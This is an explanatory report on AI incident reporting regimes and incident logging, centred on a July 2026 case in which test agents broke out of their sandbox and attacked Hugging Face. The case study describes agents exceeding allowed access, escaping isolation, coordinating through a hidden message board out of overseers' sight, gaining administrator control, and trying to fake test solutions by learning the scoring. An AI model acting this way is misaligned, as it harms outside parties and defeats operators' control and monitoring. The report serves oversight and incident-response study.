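# Voluntary and Mandatory Sharing of AI Incident Information

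## What counts as an AI incident and who can be told

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and sharing those records with people who can use them. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had similar reporting systems for decades. In AI the practice is new, and much of it is still voluntary for companies.

Usually, a developer notices that its system has done something harmful or unexpected, often before anyone outside the company knows, and its staff must decide what to record and whom to tell. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked what a laboratory would do if it found a dangerous capability or a security flaw in its own model. It could tell the public, notify the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release. The choice depends partly on what the company thinks has happened, and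 the terms for describing incidents are still unsettled.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The common starting point is a set of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad enough to cover psychological harm (as injury to health), a company's financial loss (as harm to property) and deliberate misuse (as a form of use). A model can also cause an incident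 before its release, for instance if its training infringes copyright.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to harm but didn't. A flaw in a system's design can also be a hazard, even if it hasn't yet had any effect.

Perset and Aranda also grade incidents by severity. A serious incident involves a death, serious damage to health or something comparably grave. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one, which is why the definition includes a series of events. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since written their own terms for the events that a company must report.

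Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual for a public collection of cases, also count near misses, but only when something independent of the system prevented the harm. Their database can record a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built into the system.

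### Control incidents

Definitions based on harm fit awkwardly with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own by using software tools, because an agent can do something alarming without hurting anyone. In October 2026, three months after the breach at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) addressed such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Under their definition, a control incident happens when an agent does something significant and uninstructed that undermines the limits its operator set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge of the agent. The actions count whether or not they affect an outsider. A control near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent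 risk of becoming a control incident.

"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and the attack as the primary cause.

A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a system or its information, whereas a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without authorisation. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unapproved payment, writing to strangers, or moving machinery without permission. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented a similar distinction to a NIST workshop in May 2026, between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject that causes harm. Their second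 category is broader than the control incident because it includes cases where a model does exactly what a criminal asks.

Suppose an agent in a company's test environment finds a way onto the internet, and a monitor cuts it off before it affects anything. Under the agencies' definition, this is probably a control incident, because the agent has already broken a limit. Under the OECD's definition, it is at most a hazard. The AI Incident Database would probably leave it out, since Atherton and McGregor exclude by default errors that stay inside testing and have no consequences. Even a company that wanted to be honest about the event could choose a definition under which it is not an incident.

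### Four things a company can do with what it knows

"Reporting" is a loose word for at least four different acts.

A company can log the event by keeping the evidence, working out what the system did and with what access, and recording who followed up. A log alone doesn't inform anyone outside, but a company can't give an accurate warning about something it failed to record. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore set out a separate practice for collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, ahead of the three that concern telling other people. They also advise companies to open a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no such channel for users. They cite a European Commission poll that suggests the channel matters because whoever runs the service tends to hear about problems first. Consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service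 provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent.

A company can warn affected parties, the people and organisations outside it that the incident harmed or exposed. They can then change passwords, restore data and look for further damage. To do this, they need to know quickly what the AI system accessed or changed and when, but they can usually wait to learn why it did so.

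Other developers have little use for the victim's name, but knowing the mechanism lets them test their own models for the same weakness before it causes trouble again. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for the companies that train the most capable models, calls this information sharing and distinguishes it from incident reporting. In FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and serves collective learning. Incident reporting runs one way, usually from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event, and serves oversight. Contact with affected parties falls under a third category, incident response, which aims to contain the damage. FMF runs an information-sharing exchange for its members and has no part in mandatory reporting.

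Finally, a company can notify the government or the public. A government can judge whether an event calls for an official response, compare it with what other companies have reported, and issue standards or penalties. Among the public, researchers can look for patterns, insurers can price the risk, and customers can switch to another company. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the two audiences under separate practices. The separation makes sense because an agency can hold details of an unrepaired security flaw that would help attackers if the company published them.

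Notifying an authority, telling the victim and warning other developers are separate acts, and none can replace another. A company can promptly notify an authority without telling the victim, or apologise to the victim without warning a competitor that is training a model with the same fault.

### Voluntary, mandatory and hybrid regimes

Reporting is mandatory when the law requires a company to notify a named authority of certain incidents, and voluntary when no such duty applies. The terms refer only to the legal duty, not to who receives the report or how public it becomes. For example, a company may voluntarily report an incident to a regulator, and a mandatory report may stay confidential.

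A hybrid regime combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a duty to report defined incidents promptly, a voluntary channel for other events, and an easily accessible form for reports from the public. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate significant cases, modelled on the boards that investigate transport accidents.

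Incident reporting systems differ in more than whether they are voluntary or mandatory. Wei and Heim compared systems in nine American industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals, and identified seven dimensions on which they differ. Purpose affects the other dimensions most. A system can aim to help people learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them, but few systems succeed at both, because a company that expects a fine has a strong incentive not to report. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

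Who should report, and to whom, depends partly on the purpose of reporting. Developers know most about their own models, but users, employees and outside researchers see failures that developers miss. A regulator can act on a report, but people may report more frankly to an agency without enforcement powers. This is partly why NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects confidential safety reports from American aviation.

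The reporting threshold is the set of conditions an event must meet before a duty to report applies. A high threshold excludes near misses, which make up most incidents, at least in medicine. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A low threshold gives the recipient too many reports of doubtful use, and a vague one lets companies argue that their case falls outside it. Mandates in other industries generally cover grave harm, which leaves room for voluntary reporting of less serious incidents.

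Shorter deadlines produce faster but less accurate reports. For serious incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a brief notice soon after discovery and a fuller account once the company has investigated. In a confidential system, the recipient knows the reporter's identity but doesn't disclose it, while in an anonymous system even the recipient doesn't know it. Anonymity protects an employee who fears reprisals, but it can make follow-up questions impossible.

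*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form with 29 fields, meant for both voluntary and mandatory systems. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The names of the system and the company behind it are optional, though a country that adopts the form may make more fields compulsory.

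### What the public databases hold

People outside the companies who study AI incidents rely largely on public databases. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and its editors build each entry from published sources. Atherton and McGregor state that the editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

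Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new database entries between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. Of these, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and 11 concerned agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton rightly warns against reading these figures as rates. The batch includes many cases from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. According to the database's leaderboard, Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents and the next named person 93, so one editor's curiosity can change the counts substantially.

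According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. In late February 2026 the OECD listed about 13,664 incidents and hazards. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to register as a separate event, so a company's admission about the cause may appear as a new event. The OECD acknowledges that the collection probably covers only some of the incidents and hazards that occur. A channel for direct submissions is still in development.

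Counts from either source can't measure risk. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in reports may mean that AI has become more dangerous per use, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. They compared 75 self-driving-car incidents from the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports. Because California also records miles driven, its reports can be used to calculate a collision rate. Most AI systems have no comparable data, but demand for numbers is still strong. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud a "default business model", and within four days a Guardian headline reported the post as the findings of a "study".

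The more basic limit is that both collections depend on what the press found or what someone chose to submit. If an agent bypasses its restrictions in a laboratory and staff shut it down within hours, neither will include the incident unless the developer discloses it.

### The two positions

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that developers will share more, and sooner, with a recipient that can't punish them. FMF warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against rules that accidentally trigger a duty to report when companies share information with each other. Croxton and colleagues propose that the government run a confidential hub at an agency with no enforcement role.

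Supporters of a legal duty to report incidents argue that the company with the most to lose from a disclosure should not decide whether to make it. They say a duty gives a regulator, who has the power to act, comparable facts from every developer, including reluctant ones.

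## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not told the agents to do this and did not realise it had happened until a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face noticed first and published a warning without knowing whose agents were responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they got past its technical limits. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

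Almost everything the public knows about the months before the breach comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from a technical report it published on 26 August. Staff noticed some of the events in that report as they happened, but investigators found others only afterwards, when they reviewed old records. This matters for judging the company, because it could not have logged events that nobody had noticed.

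### Signs in April and May

OpenAI's timeline begins on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to let its agents install software packages. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file there. It doesn't report that anyone noticed at the time, and a single file would hardly have looked alarming.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a file it needed for its task. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. OpenAI again does not name anyone who saw the practice begin.

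By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet from places where OpenAI had meant to deny them access. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". As far as OpenAI has disclosed, this team was the first to notice anything. OpenAI hasn't identified the team or said whether it recorded what it saw, tried to stop the access or told anyone else. This omission is serious because the July breach depended on agents passing information to each other and getting onto the internet, and the team had seen both.

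Investigators later found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and again on 26 May, when they also created material on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity with the July breach, and says it came from unrelated research. It isn't clear whether the internal team's observation included any of this. Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, however, OpenAI probably had a control incident in May, about six weeks before the breach.

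### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Responders had correctly identified the source of the activity, so the failure here was in judging how much it mattered.

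OpenAI's responders had also missed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they found the evidence only in July. On 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control of the service. They opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

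According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. But one team had seen the board in late May, and on-call staff had traced it on 27 June. The leaders were dealing with a service that agents had compromised and crashed, and they oversaw a reasonable repair for a compromised service. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI concedes that nobody yet understood what the board and the internet access implied for containment.

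The repair soon failed, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They had a new message board that afternoon. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. No alarm at OpenAI linked this activity to the company's own tests. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July.

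### What a joined record could have changed

If the responders on 5 July had been able to find the late-May observation and the 27 June alert in the same log as the outage, they would have had three reports about the same service in about six weeks. The first described agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, the second described them still exchanging messages a month later, and the third described agents in control of the server. The outage alone called for a repair, but the three reports together would have given the team reason to ask whether to restart the agents at all before someone understood what they were doing. The team had already interrupted the tests to make its repairs, so the cautious choice on 7 July was to wait longer.

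OpenAI partly accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post, published the same day, that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure. OpenAI does not specify in either document which signals it means or what the earlier response would have been. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than the company did, since an earlier response might still have been the wrong one.

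There are good reasons to doubt that a log would have been enough. The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, so a log would have included their reassuring advice along with the facts. Engineers also could not have learned what to repair from a fuller record, because the agents used a different flaw in July from the one that OpenAI had just closed. A combined record could have helped only if it had led someone to keep the tests stopped or to watch them much more closely after the restart. That seems fairly likely, because the three reports look much worse together than any of them does alone, but nobody can now know what would have been decided.

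OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor its agents' written reasoning and actions as they work, and to send staff an urgent message when something looks dangerous. The company estimates that this system, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

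The estimate is plausible, because many agents discussed in plain words what they were doing, but it is a company's judgement in hindsight about its own product. For its review of past runs, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If its current system includes those adjustments, it would probably recognise the same events. OpenAI also doesn't state how many false alarms the system produces, and a warning is easier to dismiss when it arrives among hundreds of others. The run continued after the alert of 27 June, even though that alert came two weeks before the breach, which is far more notice than a day.

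### Who was told, and when

The quickest sharing in the case took place before the breach. On 6 July, one day after the responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory, OpenAI told JFrog, which develops Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI was following a long-standing custom among security researchers of reporting a flaw privately to the vendor, so that the vendor can fix it for every customer. It later worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and test the patches.

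A software flaw has an obvious owner to notify, but even inside OpenAI there was no obvious person to tell about strange behaviour by a group of agents. The company acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. As a result, Artifactory's vendor, JFrog, knew within a day what was wrong with its software, while OpenAI's own response leaders were still unaware of the message board. The notice to JFrog was useful, but it could not have warned Hugging Face about the agents because it concerned only the software.

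Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. Its staff had reconstructed much of what the agents did from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they could not tell which model the agents used. They suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions, but both guesses were wrong, and only the developer could have corrected them.

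OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert about its research systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared their findings and established that they were investigating the same event.

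A day later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced publicly that its models were responsible, before it had finished its investigation. The original statement described a test that had gone wrong in a new way, but left out the message board, the observation in May, the alert in June and the restart after the outage. Its readers would not have learned that there had been warnings. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is harsh, but the statement did devote a good deal of space to how capable the models were and to OpenAI's programme for giving security teams access to them.

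Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. When both companies published updates a few days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI's list newly disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of those services directly.

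Later disclosures traced the incident to earlier dates. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that it originated in a test on 7 May (Fortune, 2026). The technical report of 26 August dated the first sign to 20 April and disclosed the late-May observation and the 27 June decision. Outsiders thus learned that OpenAI staff had seen warnings only five weeks after the first statement. A difficult investigation took some of that time, but the company could have mentioned the 5 July security incident on 21 July, since its own responders had handled it only two weeks earlier. The law may not have required a report. The Next Web doubted that Europe's rules cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

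### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI also invited two non-profits to examine what its agents had done: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They describe the terms of the investigation and their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report.

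OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they collaborated. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the nature of the ExploitGym test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the compromise, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. As a result, nobody independent has examined the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June or the decision to restart on 7 July, and the public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what before the breach.

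Under the agreement, the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they have marked it. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

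The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. They then traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from their set. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent, and invited them back to work on a larger collection. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board. This is good evidence for the voluntary approach, because OpenAI provided more data once the investigators had shown what was missing. But the decision was OpenAI's, and when METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, the company had at first preferred to continue with the smaller set and have the report describe its limits, because collecting the rest would take time.

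The investigation expanded and corrected OpenAI's account. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke in to get the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and that most wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass off a false solution as a real one. The two motives overlapped. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scoring and 89 in existing solutions, although the investigators had no time to check those labels carefully. The correction matters to other developers running the same test, because hiding the answers more securely would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

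Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none did. The investigators also established that the original instructions told the agents to solve each task only in the intended way. Forlini (2026) had pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published those instructions.

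A large share of the agents, including those that had been coordinating the attack, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not discover why. The attack had therefore lost much of its force before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read most of it. They didn't catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

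The strongest objection to an inquiry like this is that it can be only as independent as its host allows, and METR's own account partly supports that objection. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for its openness and for setting a precedent. Their candour makes the report more credible on the questions it covers, but it can't make up for the questions OpenAI left out. An agency such as the one CSET proposes would be better placed to investigate those, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

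### Who can now stop a run

In its post of 26 August, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. To fix this, it is adding a protocol for misbehaving agents to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule would have required the on-call staff of 27 June to escalate their finding, regardless of how important they thought it was.

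The protocol is also meant to specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the authority to make the main decisions, including pausing or ending a run, isolating systems, notifying affected parties "where appropriate", and approving a restart. The provision on restarts addresses the decision of 7 July, when the tests resumed although the response leaders lacked much of the relevant information. The rule on notification is weaker. OpenAI has published no deadline for telling an affected party and no criteria for when notification is appropriate, and the protocol as described contains no commitment to warn other developers.

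For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's monitoring system calls in staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. The 30-minute limit would also have made a difference on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents took over a server and gained access to a large store of OpenAI's internal credentials. Nearly all of this happened after the first 30 minutes. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it calls don't respond.

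Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still holding back some of its model work, including the release of its next model, Astra, when it published these measures. Parts of the protocol were still in development. OpenAI was also still reviewing how its staff had handled the earlier signals, so it wrote the new escalation rules before it had publicly explained why the late-May observation never reached the people who needed it.

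## How an incident log can stop small problems from growing

An incident log lets a company compare events that different teams noticed at different times and act on a pattern before it does serious harm. The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 depend on such a record at several points. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described them as the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the environments in which developers test agents.

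The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They divide the work into five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI", in line with the US government's current usage.

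### Seven steps from an odd event to a tested repair

A log prevents harm only if its entries lead to action. Staff have to record the event, classify it, link it to earlier entries, escalate it if it meets a set threshold, assign an owner, fix the cause and check that the fix works. Each skipped step causes a different kind of failure.

If nobody records an event, only the people who saw it know about it, and the company may delete the underlying data before anyone asks for it. Automated monitors can create many of the entries, but they miss a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A log therefore needs a simple form that any employee can fill in, as well as the channel for outsiders that the agencies recommend.

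With fixed criteria for classifying events, the person on duty doesn't have to decide alone, under pressure, whether something matters. Linking events stops each team from treating its own as a one-off. Escalation passes the decision to someone with the authority to stop the work, which didn't happen after OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

Even after escalation, several teams may know about a problem while each expects another to deal with it, so the entry needs a named owner and a date. The owner has to fix the cause, not just the visible result. For example, deleting a file that an agent shouldn't have written leaves the agent able to write another. Finally, someone has to try to reproduce the original behaviour and look for other routes to the same result. Otherwise the company may close the entry after a repair that fails, as OpenAI's did in July.

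### Criteria for severity

The agencies advise companies to set their indicators, criteria and severity scores before anything goes wrong, and to cover near misses as well as control incidents. They also recommend drills of the whole response, including reporting. They name two factors that affect severity: what the agent did without instruction, and how much this affected systems inside or outside the company.

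A useful scale also needs to reflect the harm the same action could have caused with more time or wider access. Otherwise, an agent that finds a working password but happens not to use it would score close to zero.

Companies have no common severity scale to adopt. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the subjects for future work, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of classifying AI incidents, so one company may rate an incident "moderate" that another would call "severe". Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. For now each company sets both the scale and the threshold, and it could set them so that few of its own events qualify. If it published its criteria, outsiders could at least notice that it had done so.

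The government's own wording varies too. In its announcement of the practices, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the joint definition doesn't require real-world impacts. A company that relied on the announcement could leave out many of the contained events that make a log valuable. NSA also gives three examples that would serve as starting categories: reaching systems or tools the agent has no permission to use, moving sensitive data, and exploiting a flaw to gain access. These examples don't include the unapproved payments and messages to strangers that the joint definition covers.

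### What an entry should contain

What a company needs to keep as evidence depends on which explanations it may later want to test.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent perceives, understands, decides or acts. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, and weak screening of incoming text is a system factor. The two causes have different fixes. The developer can improve the screening, and whoever runs the agent can block such sites.

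To test these explanations, investigators need records of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. The activity records should include the agent's written reasoning, which public databases usually lack because companies consider it sensitive. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve the organisational context, such as recent design changes, the company's documented safeguards, and how staff approved or escalated decisions. Without this context, an inquiry may be unable to explain why people allowed the agent to continue.

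The table combines these recommendations with what staff need in order to carry an event through the seven steps.

| Field | What to enter | When |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Start and end of the event, time of discovery, team, test or product | At once |
| Discovery | The monitor, employee or outsider that noticed it | At once |
| Agent | Model version, standing instructions, software connecting the model to its tools | At once |
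| Task and limits | The instructions given and the limit the agent crossed | At once |
| Access | Tools, accounts and permissions available to the agent | At once |
| Actions | Activity records and written reasoning, or a link to them | At once |
| Effects | Systems, data and people affected, including outsiders | At once, then update |
| Severity | Actual harm and plausible worst case, scored separately | At once, then update |
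| Links | Earlier entries with the same service, model, credential or behaviour | Within days |
| Decisions | Who chose to continue, pause or restart, and what they knew | As they happen |
| Notification | Whom the company told and when, or its reason for telling nobody | As it happens |
| Owner | A named person and a deadline | On escalation |
| Cause | Contributing factors, each marked as known or possible | After investigation |
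| Repair and check | The change made, the test of it and the person who confirmed it | Before closing |

People disagree about how much a first report should say about the cause. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis" but did not explain how to do the analysis or what information to use. Their own framework lists what a report should include and, separately, what companies should retain for investigators who ask. Asking for causal detail early can help, because staff remember more in the first days and a report with no account of the cause gives other developers little to compare with their own cases.

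Early explanations are often wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which later suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face breach, that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, was only partly right.

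Much of the disagreement disappears if the form separates how an agent did something from why. A first report should require the account or flaw that the agent used, which staff can often identify within hours. The motive may take months to work out, so it should be left for later. Developers could mark the motive as "known" or "potential", as analysts do for technical causes in a classification scheme that Sidhu and colleagues describe.

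Keeping this much evidence creates a privacy risk, because records of an agent's work may contain users' messages and files. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names doesn't fully solve the problem. A company can store the raw records separately, with tighter access, and put only a link in the log. Standards for handling this evidence are still some way off. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants that May, lists evidence collection as future work, along with an update to the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

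### An invented example of linking and false alarms

In this invented example, an AI developer scores each event from 1 to 10 and sends any that score 6 or more to its head of security. It also adds up the scores of entries that involve the same internal service, fall within 30 days of each other and come from at least two teams. If the total reaches 8, it sends the whole group to the head of security. In March, four teams log events that involve the scheduler, a service that starts computing jobs at set times.

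| Date | Team | What the agent did | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Coding tools | Scheduled a job to run after its own session had ended | 2 | 2 |
| 9 March | Data analysis | Ran a scheduled job with wider permissions than its own | 3 | 5 |
| 17 March | Evaluations | Used a scheduled job to fetch a web page it had no permission to open | 4 | 9 |
| 24 March | Customer support | Cancelled another team's job to free up capacity | 3 | 12 |

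No single event reaches 6, and each team could reasonably stop the job, tighten its own settings and move on. But on 17 March the total reaches 9, and the head of security sees the first three entries together. In these, agents found ways to keep working after their sessions ended, gain extra permissions and reach the internet. The scheduler turns out to run every job with the scheduler's own broad permissions instead of those of the agent that requested the job. One repair fixes all three problems, and if staff make it within the week, it also prevents the fourth.

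Adding scores is crude, since eight trivial events count for as much as two fairly worrying ones. The total only determines when a person looks at the group, and that person must still judge what the events mean together. The company also needs a rule for counting repeated events, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise pass any threshold in a minute. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. For a log like this one, a sensible rule would be to make one entry per run and note the number of repetitions.

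A threshold of 4 would have brought the scheduler to the head of security's attention on 9 March, eight days earlier, but it would also produce more false alarms. Suppose the log produces 200 linked groups a month, and four of them reveal a weakness that could lead to serious harm. At a threshold of 8, staff escalate 12 groups, including three of those four, while at a threshold of 4 they escalate 90, including all four. The lower threshold finds one more real weakness but adds 77 false alarms.

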